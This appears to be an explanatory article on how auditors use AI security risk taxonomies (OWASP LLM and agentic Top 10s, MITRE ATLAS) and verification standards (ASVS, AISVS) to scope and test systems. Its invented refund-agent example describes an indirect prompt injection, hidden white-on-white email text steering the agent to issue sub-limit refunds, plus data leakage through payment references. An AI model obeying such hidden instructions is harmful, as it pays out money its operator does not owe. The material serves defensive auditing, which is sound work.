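# Risk taxonomies and verification standards in AI security: what each can prove and how auditors use them

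## What risk taxonomies and verification standards are

A security audit checks a system against a list of things that should be true of it. Audits of AI systems use two kinds of document. A risk taxonomy names and groups threats, weaknesses or harms, so that people know what can go wrong. A verification standard lists requirements, each worded so that an auditor can decide whether a system meets it. Both are usually numbered lists, and organisations have often audited against a taxonomy as if it were a standard.

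An auditor, also called an assessor or verifier, is a person or body that checks evidence against requirements. A requirement is one statement in a standard that must be true of the system or organisation under audit. Evidence is any record, observation or test result that the auditor uses to judge whether a requirement is met. A control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, such as a password check or a rule that a manager signs off large payments.

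Security engineers developed both kinds of document for websites long before they needed them for AI. The pair that became the model for later ones comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a largely volunteer community that publishes free guidance. Its taxonomy is the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious security risks in web applications, and its verification standard is the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS).

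### How a list for education became a standard

The press release *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities* (Williams, 2003) announced the first Top 10 in January 2003. In it, Williams complained that organisations spent heavily on securing their networks and forgot the applications. Stephen Christey, an editor at the US research organisation MITRE, already expected that customers could also use the list to ask vendors to meet a minimum set of expectations and to see which vendors fell short.

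OWASP at first encouraged this. It described the ten entries as vulnerabilities that needed immediate repair and invited companies to join those that had adopted the list as "a minimum standard" (OWASP, 2004). The payment card industry went further. According to MITRE, the 2004 list was required for compliance with version 1.1 of the industry's data security standard, PCI DSS.

Three years later the project reversed its position. van der Stock, Williams and Wichers (2007), in *Top 10 2007*, called the new edition "first and foremost an education piece, not a standard" and asked readers not to adopt it as policy without talking to OWASP first. Many did so anyway. Andrew van der Stock, who led that edition, said in an interview for Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You’re Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020) that this happened because the list is approachable, and people see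 ten items and conclude that those are all they need to do.

OWASP did not keep firmly to its 2007 position. OWASP (2017) conceded that the Top 10 had become the de facto standard for application security, and said it had written that year's issues "in a testable way" to help organisations adopt them. In the same passage, it referred anyone who needed "a true standard" to ASVS. In the 2021 edition, OWASP more bluntly told readers who insisted on coding or testing against the Top 10 to treat it as the bare minimum and a starting point.

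### Why tests cannot settle every entry

OWASP's reason is that the Top 10 documents risks, and tests cannot always find a risk. Its first example is insecure design, which it says most forms of testing cannot detect. Suppose a shop decides to refund anyone who can quote an order number. The programmers may implement that policy correctly, and a tool that looks for coding mistakes will then find none.

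Its other example is logging and monitoring. A tool that scans source code can detect that logging is absent, but it may be unable to determine whether the application logs the breaches that matter. A penetration tester, someone who attacks an application with its owner's permission, may be able to set off an alarm in a test environment, but test environments are rarely watched as closely as the live system. OWASP says an auditor has to interview staff and ask for a sample of real incident responses to learn whether logging works in practice.

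The current edition, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), draws on donated data from more than 2.8 million applications, but the editors used that data to fill only eight of the ten places. Practitioners chose the other two in a survey, because some important risks may never show up reliably in tests. One of their choices was logging and alerting failures, which the editors expect the data always to understate. Software supply chain failures, which reach an application through third-party components or build systems, occurred least often in the data but had the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. The editors attribute the low count to the difficulty of testing. Including a risk partly because tests miss it is sensible when the list is meant as a warning, but it makes the list awkward to use as a test plan.

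*OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by a consultant at the security firm NVISO, examines how well an outside penetration tester, who may see neither the source code nor the servers, can test each of the ten categories. Such a tester is well placed to find broken access control, injection and authentication failures, but needs to be told who should have access to what in order to distinguish faults from intended behaviour. For cryptography, the tester can see a weak connection but probably not how the application stores its data. Insecure design and logging fall outside a normal engagement. NVISO concludes that customers should not ask for, and testers should not offer, a penetration test "according to the Top 10". The firm sells assessments based on ASVS, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its account of design and logging agrees with OWASP's own.

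The categories have also grown wider. By NVISO's count, OWASP has added twelve over the years and removed only seven, merging categories to make room. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a site to run hostile code in a visitor's browser, once had its own entry and is now part of the injection category. Wider categories give newcomers fewer names to learn, but they make it harder to say whether an application passed on injection.

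ASVS is OWASP's standard for people who need to test application security. The project began in 2008, and OWASP describes its main aim as making commercial security verification more consistent in coverage and rigor. Without an agreed list of requirements, two firms can both sell a "web security test" but do quite different amounts of work. Version 5.0.0 appeared on 30 May 2025. Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* reports about 350 requirements in 17 categories, while OWASP's *ASVS* page in its developer guide gives 286 for the earlier version 4.0.3.

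OWASP has compared the two documents use by use. The table groups together the uses that received the same verdict.

| Use | Top 10 (2021 edition) | ASVS |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Yes | (no entry) |
| Training | Entry level | Comprehensive |
| Coding standard, secure code review, peer review checklist, penetration testing, tool support | Bare minimum | Yes |
| Design and architecture, unit testing, integration testing, secure supply chain | Occasionally | Yes |

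OWASP recommends the Top 10 without reservation only for awareness, a use for which it leaves the ASVS column blank. The "Yes" it gives ASVS for design and architecture is probably out of date, because it predates the removal of the architectural requirements in version 5. Yardeni (2026), presenting that version as a member of the ASVS working group, explained that the group had dropped them to concentrate on properties of the finished application. For each candidate requirement, the group asked whether an application would be specifically less secure without it. ASVS now gives auditors less help with design questions than the comparison suggests.

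### The difference in logical form

The Top 10 and a standard contain different kinds of statement, so better wording would not turn one into the other. Injection is fifth in the 2025 list, and the entry's core claim is that some applications treat an attacker's input as a command. If W(x) means "x has a weakness of this type", the claim is ∃x W(x), which means that at least one such application exists. Attackers proved this long ago, and nothing an auditor finds in one particular application could make it false.

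Under requirement 1.2.5 of ASVS 5.0.0, as OWASP quotes it, the auditor must verify that the application protects against operating-system command injection. The auditor must also verify that the application's calls to the operating system either keep the command separate from the user's data or encode the data so that it cannot act as a command. The requirement has the form P(s), where s is the system under audit and P is the required property. Because P may be true of one application and false of another, someone has to check each application.

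No conclusion about s follows from ∃x W(x). The entry gives the auditor a reason to test s for injection, but the proof has to come from the testing. Finding an injection flaw in s proves W(s), while finding none shows only that the attempted attacks failed. To show that s has no injection weakness, the auditor would have to rule out every injection attack, including those nobody has thought of yet.

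A requirement can narrow what an auditor has to check to a manageable amount. The second half of requirement 1.2.5 covers every call that the application makes to the operating system, and one unsafe call refutes it. But a given version of the code contains a finite set of calls, so an auditor with the source code can go through them or show that they all pass through one function that does the encoding. The first half, "protects against OS command injection", is nearly as open-ended as the taxonomy entry, and an auditor who reports a pass on it relies heavily on the second half. Being in a standard therefore does not by itself make a statement easy to check. A pass can prove that this version had the stated property when the auditor examined it.

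The same reasoning explains why no vendor can honestly advertise a tool with full coverage of the Top 10. The tool would have to detect or stop every weakness under every heading, which is impossible for insecure design because a bad design decision may leave no pattern in the code. OWASP discourages all such claims "because it's simply untrue", and calls ASVS the only acceptable choice for tool vendors. Claims to cover a narrower heading can also mislead. The 2025 edition lists 248 of the 968 entries in MITRE's dictionary of software weaknesses under its ten headings, 38 of them under injection. A vendor can claim to cover injection with a scanner that recognises only two or three of those 38. If the vendor lists ASVS requirement numbers instead, the buyer can see which ones are missing.

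Tools prove no more under ASVS than they do without it. OWASP's early guidance on using the standard, *Some Guidance on the Verification Process*, warned that tools usually can't show that an application is free of a given weakness throughout. They may find some types of cross-site scripting and miss others. At the lowest level of verification, OWASP let an application pass a requirement if it passed the tool's signatures, which are stored patterns of known flaws. The report had to explain what the signatures do, so that readers could see how limited the claim was.

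### The AI counterparts, and standards for organisations

The AI counterpart of the web list is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models. The current edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, is dated 3 August 2026. The counterpart of ASVS is OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which has 191 requirements for AI systems. Like those in ASVS, they are worded as things for an auditor to verify.

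OWASP distinguishes the LLM list from AISVS in the same way as the older pair. It classifies the LLM list as awareness material and describes AISVS as the source of detailed controls against the risks on that list. The LLM list does include mitigation advice, but advice to limit what a model may do is not yet a statement that an auditor can judge true or false of a particular company's software.

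Buyers of audits easily confuse verification standards with management-system standards, which are a separate family. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation governs its use of AI. ISO/IEC 27001 is the older equivalent for information security. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* contrasts the organisational controls in ISO/IEC 27001 with the concrete requirements ASVS gives development teams. OWASP leaves governance out of AISVS, reasoning that ISO/IEC 42001 and other frameworks already cover it.

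A requirement in a management-system standard is also a statement about a particular thing, in this case an organisation. An auditor can check whether a company reviews its AI risks every year, but the answer does not settle whether the company's chatbot leaks customer data. A well-run company can release a flawed product, and a careless one can have a product that is sound for now. An application can become vulnerable without any change to its code when attackers find new methods, as van der Stock and colleagues warned in 2007. Auditing the product reveals little about whether anyone would notice, but an audit of the organisation at least covers who is responsible for noticing.

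### The running example: a refund agent

In this invented example, a retailer runs an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. The agent reads customer emails, searches customer records and issues refunds. A human employee must approve refunds above 100 euros.

The threat is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, so that the model follows them. Here the attacker, who needs only the retailer's email address, writes an ordinary complaint about a late parcel. The attacker adds a sentence at the bottom, in white text on a white background, saying that the support team has already checked the claim and that the agent should refund 95 euros to a certain account. The retailer's software passes the whole email to the model as text, along with the retailer's own instructions,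 and the model may act on the attacker's sentence as though the retailer had written it. If it does, the agent issues the refund, and no employee sees it because 95 euros is below the limit.

According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection remains first in the 2026 list. That gives the retailer good reason to worry about the agent, but a risk's rank doesn't show whether this particular agent would obey this particular email.

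Now suppose a standard contained this requirement, also invented: "Verify that the refund service refuses any refund above 100 euros that lacks a recorded human approval." An auditor could read the refund service's code, attempt a refund of 101 euros, and compare a sample of large refunds with the approval records. If all three checks pass, the auditor has good evidence that the control works for large refunds. That evidence doesn't apply to the 95-euro refund. Twenty such emails would cost the retailer 1,900 euros without breaking the rule.

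A real requirement leaves a similar gap. Requirement C9.4.3 of AISVS 1.0, as quoted by OWASP, is that "agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule". The agent must regularly change the keys it uses to identify itself to other software, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. This doesn't protect against the white-on-white sentence, because the agent makes the payment itself with valid credentials and no key is stolen.

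The retailer could therefore achieve conformity, which means meeting a standard's requirements, and still lose money to the attack. Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone has checked. It applies only to that claim, which here is about refunds above 100 euros.

The approval rule is still a reasonable control. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announcement of the LLM list's 2026 edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, argues that security teams should assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable limits on what it can access, decide and do. The approval rule is such a limit if the refund service enforces it. If the rule appears only in the model's instructions, the attacker can try to override it by email. The retailer's policy document would read the same in both cases, so the auditor has to look at the software.

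An audit's scope is the system, versions, components, period and requirements it covers, so it determines how much software the auditor examines. Auditing only the language model would leave out the refund service, which has to enforce the 100-euro limit, while auditing only the refund service would leave out the email.

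## Using a risk taxonomy to set the scope of an audit

Before the refund agent is audited, someone has to decide which attacks the audit will cover. A risk taxonomy gives the auditor a list to start from. The main ones in AI security are two OWASP lists, MITRE's ATLAS and a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They differ in what they count as one entry, which matters a good deal when an auditor uses them.

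### What the main taxonomies contain

Steve Wilson wrote the first draft of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications alone, over a weekend in the spring of 2023. Contributors then chose ten vulnerabilities from more than 45 proposals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Each entry in the current edition describes a risk, attack scenarios and suggested mitigations, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

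The table lists the ten 2026 entries and their places in the previous edition, as given in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The "role" column follows OWASP's diagram, described in DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), which arranges the entries as a target with three rings. Attacks enter at the outer ring, amplifiers in the middle ring pass them on, and the impacts are at the centre.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | Role | What it covers |
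|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Entry point | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Impact | Confidential data leaving through an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | Amplifier | Damaging actions by a model with too many functions, permissions or freedoms |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Entry point | Untrustworthy models, data or components from outside |
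| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Entry point | Tampering with training data or with the model, including during fine-tuning |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Impact | Uncontrolled use that disrupts the service, runs up costs or lets attackers copy the model |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Impact | Credible but wrong output that influences a person, a workflow or another agent |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Amplifier | Extraction of system prompts, tool descriptions and other text that users do not see |
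| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Amplifier | Flaws in the numerical indexes that some applications search to find text for the model |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Amplifier | Other software acting on model output without checking it |

OWASP numbers the entries in its LLM Top 10 by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM05:2025 is improper output handling and LLM05:2026 is data and model poisoning, so a finding labelled "LLM05" is ambiguous without the year.

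The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, has another ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. ASI01 is agent goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects the agent's goal. The project leads said the LLM list covers the model as a component of an application. Once the model has tools, memory and downstream consequences, they said, the risk "moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The refund agent has tools, so its auditor needs both lists.

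MITRE ATLAS is a much larger catalogue of the methods used to attack AI systems. A tactic is the attacker's reason for a step, such as getting data out. A technique is a way of achieving it, and may have sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains case studies of particular attacks and mitigations, which are measures against techniques. Most of its tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* identifies the two that are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model to practise on.

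ATLAS grows quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in the September 2025 data, 112 in all. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics and about 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques, so the total grew by about half in eight months. EC-Council also gives the figure of 170, along with 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. Readers therefore can't tell which techniques "checked against ATLAS" refers to without a release number, which MITRE includes in the data file.

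Since 2025 MITRE has also recorded each technique's maturity, which is the strength of the evidence that it works. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" ones in a real attack. Cunningham (2026), of a MITRE research centre, reports that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity. Maturity is probably more useful than a rank to an auditor with limited time, because it describes the evidence for a specific technique.

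NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (current edition March 2025), defines and classifies attacks without ranking them or giving a headline count. It first separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI. It then sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage of the model's life when the attack happens. Indirect prompt injection has its own class because the attacker is a third party and the user may be innocent.

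### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP ranked the risks in earlier editions by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, votes counted for 75% of the ranking and records of real incidents for 25%. The project leads kept the incident weight low so that one noisy year of data would not overturn practitioners' judgment. The project collected 7,714 records and built programs called classifiers to sort them into categories. Wilson told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records, about 86%, had enough detail to sort.

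Invicti describes the vote as the judgment of hundreds of practitioners, but RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), a post by someone who worked on the list, puts the expert side at roughly 29 people. The larger number may include everyone who contributed to the document. If 29 is right, a fairly small group accounts for three-quarters of the weight.

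The top two entries on OWASP's list kept their places, and the other eight moved. Excessive agency rose three places, a move supported by both the vote and the incident record. Unbounded consumption rose four, mostly because practitioners had become more worried about costs. Voters put misinformation near the bottom, but it rose two places because it ranked near the top in the incident record. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened its scope. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to the other entries becoming more urgent.

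Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth by incidents, so it would have dropped off the list on incident data alone. OWASP attributes the low incident ranking to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. RockCyber instead points to CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws and one of the project's four sources. CVE records a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, but when a model follows an instruction in an email, there is no faulty version to name, and often no vendor agrees that anything is broken.

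A simple product shows why the incident count cannot decide between these explanations:

reported incidents = attempted attacks × share that succeed × share of successes that someone reports

OWASP's explanation makes the second factor small, and RockCyber's makes the third small. Attackers may also not have tried very often. The database contains only the product of the three factors, so Invicti goes too far when it concludes that low counts "mean the defenses are working". The white-on-white email would probably not appear in any of the four sources, because the retailer built the agent for itself and the loss is 95 euros. Misinformation may have the opposite bias, since a chatbot's wrong answer is easy to notice and to write a news story about.

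RockCyber also reports the agreement between the experts and the incidents as Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, which is compatible with both no real agreement and moderate agreement. The interval is probably so wide because the comparison covers only about a dozen categories, in which case several thousand more incidents would not narrow it much.

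Errors by the models that classify incidents could add to the uncertainty. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a way to check for such errors in its own tracker. People agree on labels for a set of incidents, and the researchers measure how often each model picks the same category.

The order also depends on how OWASP combined the vote and the data. With a weighted average of ranks, prompt injection would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. In that case, OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, such as scores, or adjusted the result afterwards.

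A better argument than counting for keeping prompt injection at the top is that instructions and data reach a model through the same channel, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo pointed out to ReversingLabs. Programmers can keep a database command separate from a user's text, much as ASVS 1.2.5 requires for operating-system commands. Soroko sees no equivalent for language models, so each defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

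### What a rank tells an auditor about one system

A rank summarises opinions and incidents across many applications, so it cannot show how likely the refund agent is to fail or how large the loss would be. Vector and embedding weaknesses, ninth on the list, are irrelevant to an application with no vector index but could be the main concern for a legal search tool built around one.

Ranks can still help an auditor divide up time before anyone has looked closely at the system. RockCyber suggests prioritising the risks on which the vote and the incidents agree. For the refund agent, this means starting with excessive agency, which seems right. Taken literally, it would also give prompt injection a lower priority, a poor choice for an agent that reads emails from strangers. RockCyber addresses this problem by also advising that evidence about an organisation's own exposure "beats any published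 ranking". To get that evidence, the auditor has to examine how the system is built.

### Choosing threats for the refund agent

The auditor starts with a drawing of the system. It has boxes for the inbox, the model, the customer records, the refund service, the employee who approves large refunds, the bank, and any supplier that hosts the model. Arrows show what passes between them.

For each arrow, the auditor asks who can put text or data into it. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide to threats and controls for all kinds of AI, adds a question about the model itself: what can it "read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges?" Suppose the answers reveal something nobody had mentioned, that the agent writes the short reference text the recipient sees on each bank transfer. The retailer thought of the refund service as a way to send money, but the agent can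 also use it to send information to the recipient.

The next step is to go through the taxonomy entry by entry. Seven of the ten LLM entries clearly apply. Prompt injection applies because strangers write the emails, sensitive information disclosure because of the payment reference, and excessive agency because the agent can pay out money on its own. Unbounded consumption applies because anyone can send ten thousand emails and make the retailer pay for the processing. Misinformation is a risk because the agent might wrongly conclude that a parcel is lost, and improper output handling because the refund service might accept whatever amount the model sends it. Hidden context exposure matters if the agent's instructions mention the 100-euro limit, because an attacker who extracts them learns that a request for 95 euros would fall under it.

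The auditor should record the reasons for leaving out the other three, because those reasons may no longer hold later. If the agent searches customer records with ordinary database queries, vector and embedding weaknesses do not apply, but they will if the retailer later adds a vector index. Supply chain and poisoning risks apply even though the retailer rents its model and trains nothing itself, because someone could have tampered with the supplier's model. If the auditor has no access to the supplier, the auditor should enter "applies, not examined" rather than "not applicable", which would hide a gap in the audit.

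ATLAS helps the auditor rule out methods of attack here. CyberDefenders notes that the techniques an attacker can use depend on how much access they have to the model. Someone with only the retailer's email address cannot inspect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The auditor can drop techniques that need those weights, unless the supplier has published them.

Finally, the auditor adds threats that the taxonomies lack. A customer claiming 190 euros could send two emails asking for 95 euros each, and no employee would see either refund. The emails contain no hidden instructions, and the model does what the retailer told it to. People could play the same trick on a human clerk, so the retailer's refund staff are more likely than an AI security specialist to think of it. It would fall under insecure design in the web Top 10, but it has no obvious place in the LLM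 list.

The table sets out three of the resulting threats.

| Threat | Path through the system | Label for later findings |
|---|---|---|
| A: hidden text in an email triggers a 95-euro refund | Email, model, refund service | LLM01:2026, with LLM03:2026 as a contributing weakness; ASI01 in the agentic list |
| B: an email makes the agent copy another customer's address into the payment reference | Email, model, customer records, bank transfer | LLM02:2026, with LLM01:2026 as the way in |
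| C: a customer splits a 190-euro claim in two | Two emails, model, refund service | The auditor's own number; no LLM entry |

The labels give everyone the same name for a problem. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports that without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". A developer can use a label such as LLM01:2026 to find background reading, and the retailer can use it to look up similar findings in last year's report. The label doesn't show how severe the problem is. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context with each test result, since the result depends on all of them.

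The finished scoping record proves that the auditor considered the threats in the table for this version of the agent. It doesn't show that the table includes every relevant threat, and it contains no evidence yet that the agent can resist the ones listed.

### What makes a taxonomy usable for an audit

Labels work best when two auditors who find the same flaw give it the same label. This requires a taxonomy with clear boundaries between entries and little overlap. Stating the unit of classification also helps, so that every entry is the same kind of thing, such as a method of attack or a type of harm.

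The LLM list does poorly on this test. Threat A enters through prompt injection and does damage because of excessive agency, so one auditor might report a single finding where another reports two. The harm, a payment to someone the retailer doesn't owe, is not one of the three impacts in OWASP's diagram. Categories also overlap for leaked credentials. Invicti explains that a password in the model's hidden context counts as both hidden context exposure and sensitive information disclosure. The LLM list isn't clearly separate from the agentic list either, since excessive agency is largely about tools but ranks third among the risks of a model as a component.

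When an auditor uses a risk taxonomy to choose threats, overlapping entries cause some duplicate work, while a gap can mean that nobody examines an attack at all. Overlap does more harm later, when a buyer compares two reports by counting the findings under each entry. ATLAS avoids some of this overlap by separating the attacker's reason from the attacker's method.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written for the AI audit firm Eticas, cites a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and argues that almost all of them stop at listing risks. The hard part of an audit is getting from a named risk to a test, from the test to a measured value, and from the value to a grade that the auditor can defend. The Eticas taxonomy has 70 active subcategories in ten categories, and the paper uses one of them, leakage of personal data, to show all three steps.

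In one example, someone gives a model an email address during a conversation, and the test measures how often the model later reveals it. GPT-4-0314 revealed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no examples of the model disclosing such data, 51% with one example and 84% with three. These rates correspond to severities of 1, 4 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The grade depends on the worst severity, so it is an E, the lowest. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide the jump from 0% to 51%.

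Their description fits the taxonomies covered here. OWASP's mitigation advice, for instance, includes no measurement or pass mark. LatticeFlow AI's library links frameworks to evaluations, but its *MITRE / ATLAS* page has none for version 5.4.0 of ATLAS. The description is weaker as a criticism, because OWASP deliberately leaves auditable requirements to AISVS.

Eticas has also shown less than the phrase "end to end" suggests. The rates are published results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark, which Eticas acknowledges using in place of a live audit. It calls the severity thresholds a first calibration. The top band for this kind of leak starts at 60%, and the example gives no evidence that 60% is a better threshold than 50% or 85%. At 85%, the same model would presumably have received a D. Eticas keeps most of its other thresholds private as part of its business, so an outside auditor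 can use the approach but cannot reproduce most of the grades.

The most useful idea in the paper is to keep a risk separate from the mechanisms that cause it. For the retailer, the risk is paying money it doesn't owe. Hidden instructions are one mechanism and split claims are another, so threats A and C belong together even though OWASP's LLM list covers only one of them. The agent's own mistakes are a third mechanism. When Galdon Clavell and colleagues list a mechanism but have no test for it, they leave a visible empty slot. An auditor can do the same without adopting the rest of their system.

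Their taxonomy also mixes different kinds of categories. Among its ten top-level categories, "Environmental Impact" is a kind of harm, "Agentic AI" is a kind of system, and "Organisational Readiness" is a quality of the organisation. Judging by the names alone, an auditor could file threat A under either "Agentic AI" or "Security and Misuse".

### Why ten tested entries do not make a safe system

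Auditors and their clients can mistake the LLM list for a complete one, as many people did with the web list. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that the LLM Top 10 is "not complete, intentionally". For example, if OWASP had based the 2026 ranking on incidents alone, prompt injection would have been missing, and an auditor who tested only what was on the list would have skipped threat A. Threat C is missing from the list as it stands.

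As with web applications, a test that finds nothing rules out only the attacks the auditor tried, so "tested for all ten" does not mean "safe from all ten". In the Eticas example, an auditor who ran only the easiest version of the test could truthfully have reported "tested for leakage of personal data, 0% disclosed", although a single example in the prompt would have raised the rate to 51%. The number of entries covered does not show how much attack testing would justify more confidence.

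The auditor can make both mistakes less likely by wording the scope statement narrowly. For the refund agent, it might read: "We considered all ten entries of the OWASP LLM list, 2026 edition. We will test this version of the agent against seven of them and against one threat we added, split claims. Vector and embedding weaknesses do not apply, because the agent has no vector index. Supply chain risks and poisoning apply, but we have no access to the model's supplier and will not examine these risks."

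## Judging whether a requirement can be tested

With the scope of the refund agent's audit settled, the auditor needs requirements to check the agent against. Two competent auditors who see the same system and evidence should reach the same verdict on a requirement, and a pass should rule out at least some systems that a buyer would want to avoid. Auditors would hardly ever disagree about "the company has a security policy", but almost any company can meet that requirement. "Nobody can trick the agent" would rule out every bad agent, but probably every good one too, and no auditor could establish that an agent meets it. Most real requirements, including those in AISVS, fall somewhere between these two.

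### What AISVS 1.0 contains

OWASP divides the 191 requirements of AISVS 1.0 into 12 chapters. Three cover a model's history: its training data, later changes, and supply chain. Five cover parts of a running system: inputs, infrastructure, access control, model output, and memory and vector databases. Two cover agents. One is about orchestration, the software that runs an agent's steps and tools, and the other is about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside tools. The last two cover resistance to attack and monitoring.

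Every requirement has a level from 1 to 3. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI systems, Level 2 is for customer-facing systems and those that process personal data, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets. The refund agent belongs at Level 2, which OWASP recommends as the minimum for most production systems. OWASP describes the levels as degrees of assurance, but a higher level adds requirements without obliging the auditor to check each one more thoroughly.

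An identifier such as v1.0-C9.4.3 gives the version, chapter, section and requirement. As with the LLM list, a number alone can be ambiguous. In an early April 2026 draft of the agent chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, 9.4.3 covered audit logs that reveal tampering. In the release, C9.4.3 covers changing an agent's credentials, which was 9.4.4 in the draft. A questionnaire from April and an audit report from September could both cite "C9.4.3" but refer to different requirements. OWASP's convention is that an identifier without a version refers to the latest text, so its meaning can change after the auditor has signed the report.

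The drafts were also much longer. An OWASP (2026) conference listing for a talk on 25 June still described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, over twice the number of requirements in the release. Some translated pages from OWASP are labelled as a working draft of version 1.0, so a page marked "1.0" may not contain the released text. In late August 2026, version 1.0 was still the latest stable release and 1.01 was in development. OWASP locks the folder of each released version but says that small fixes get no version number of their own. An auditor can avoid ambiguity about which text was used by copying the full wording of each requirement into the report.

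Requirements begin with "Verify that", followed by the property the auditor has to confirm. A quick way to judge a requirement is to ask what would make the statement after those words false. In the preface to a March 2026 draft, OWASP required that auditors be able to confirm conformity objectively, through testing, inspection or audit, and excluded subjective or aspirational guidance from the standard. This is a good rule, but the released text doesn't always follow it.

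AISVS covers only risks specific to AI and leaves ordinary application security to ASVS. ASVS covers the login page that the retailer's staff use to approve large refunds, and AISVS covers the agent's permissions in the refund service. Neither covers the retailer's decision to set the limit at 100 euros. For governance questions, OWASP refers readers to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and guides on the EU's AI Act. It doesn't define a method for assessing risk.

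A separate research wiki covers all 191 requirements in 60 pages. For each one, OWASP lists the threat it mitigates, a way to verify it (with audit steps and evidence to collect), and gaps such as immature tools and open research questions. Two auditors who both follow the wiki will probably agree more often than two who don't. But its steps are not part of the requirements, so an auditor who ignores them can still claim to have audited against AISVS. The listed gaps also help in judging testability, because a requirement is testable only in a fairly weak sense if the only known way to check it depends on an open research question.

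### Four kinds of requirement

OWASP arranges its requirements by subject, but an auditor planning the work may find it more useful to sort them by the evidence that would show whether they are met. Some requirements state a fact about configuration, and some state that a process exists. Others call for a measurement but set no threshold, and a few make a claim about all future behaviour. Several of the examples below come from the spring 2026 drafts, so they illustrate the kinds of requirement but are not reliable evidence of the released wording.

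Some requirements are about configuration, meaning that a setting must have a specified value. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard's article for the assurance firm LRQA, reports that the released MCP chapter covers allow-listed servers. An allow-list names the only servers the software will let an agent connect to. Suppose the refund agent reaches the customer records and the refund service through two MCP servers. The auditor checks that both are on the list, then tries to connect the agent to a third. Two auditors should agree if they examine the same version of the system. They also need to examine the live system, because test environments often have looser settings. Checking the list doesn't establish whether either server should be on it.

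Auditors can agree on how a system is configured and still disagree on whether it meets a requirement, if the requirement contains a term that someone still has to define. Beard also mentions, for example, human approval for high-impact actions. OWASP's April draft gave financial transfers as an example of actions that the agent's software must block until a person approves them. It left the definition of a high-risk decision to section C14.2, on organisational policy, but the release has no chapter 14. An auditor who counts every payment as high-impact would fail the refund agent, because it issues refunds of up to 100 euros without approval, while an auditor who accepts the retailer's limit would pass it.

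**The existence of a process.** OWASP's April draft also required security testing to cover runaway loops, exhausted budgets and partial failures. The refund agent could enter a runaway loop by answering a customer's out-of-office message, which would trigger another automatic reply, and so on. The auditor would ask for the test plan, the date and the results. Two auditors would agree that a test took place, but they might not agree that one test of one loop "covers" the subject. The testing also had to confirm that the agent stopped safely, so a record of a failed test would not have been enough. Many process requirements lack such a clause, so a record of any test satisfies them.

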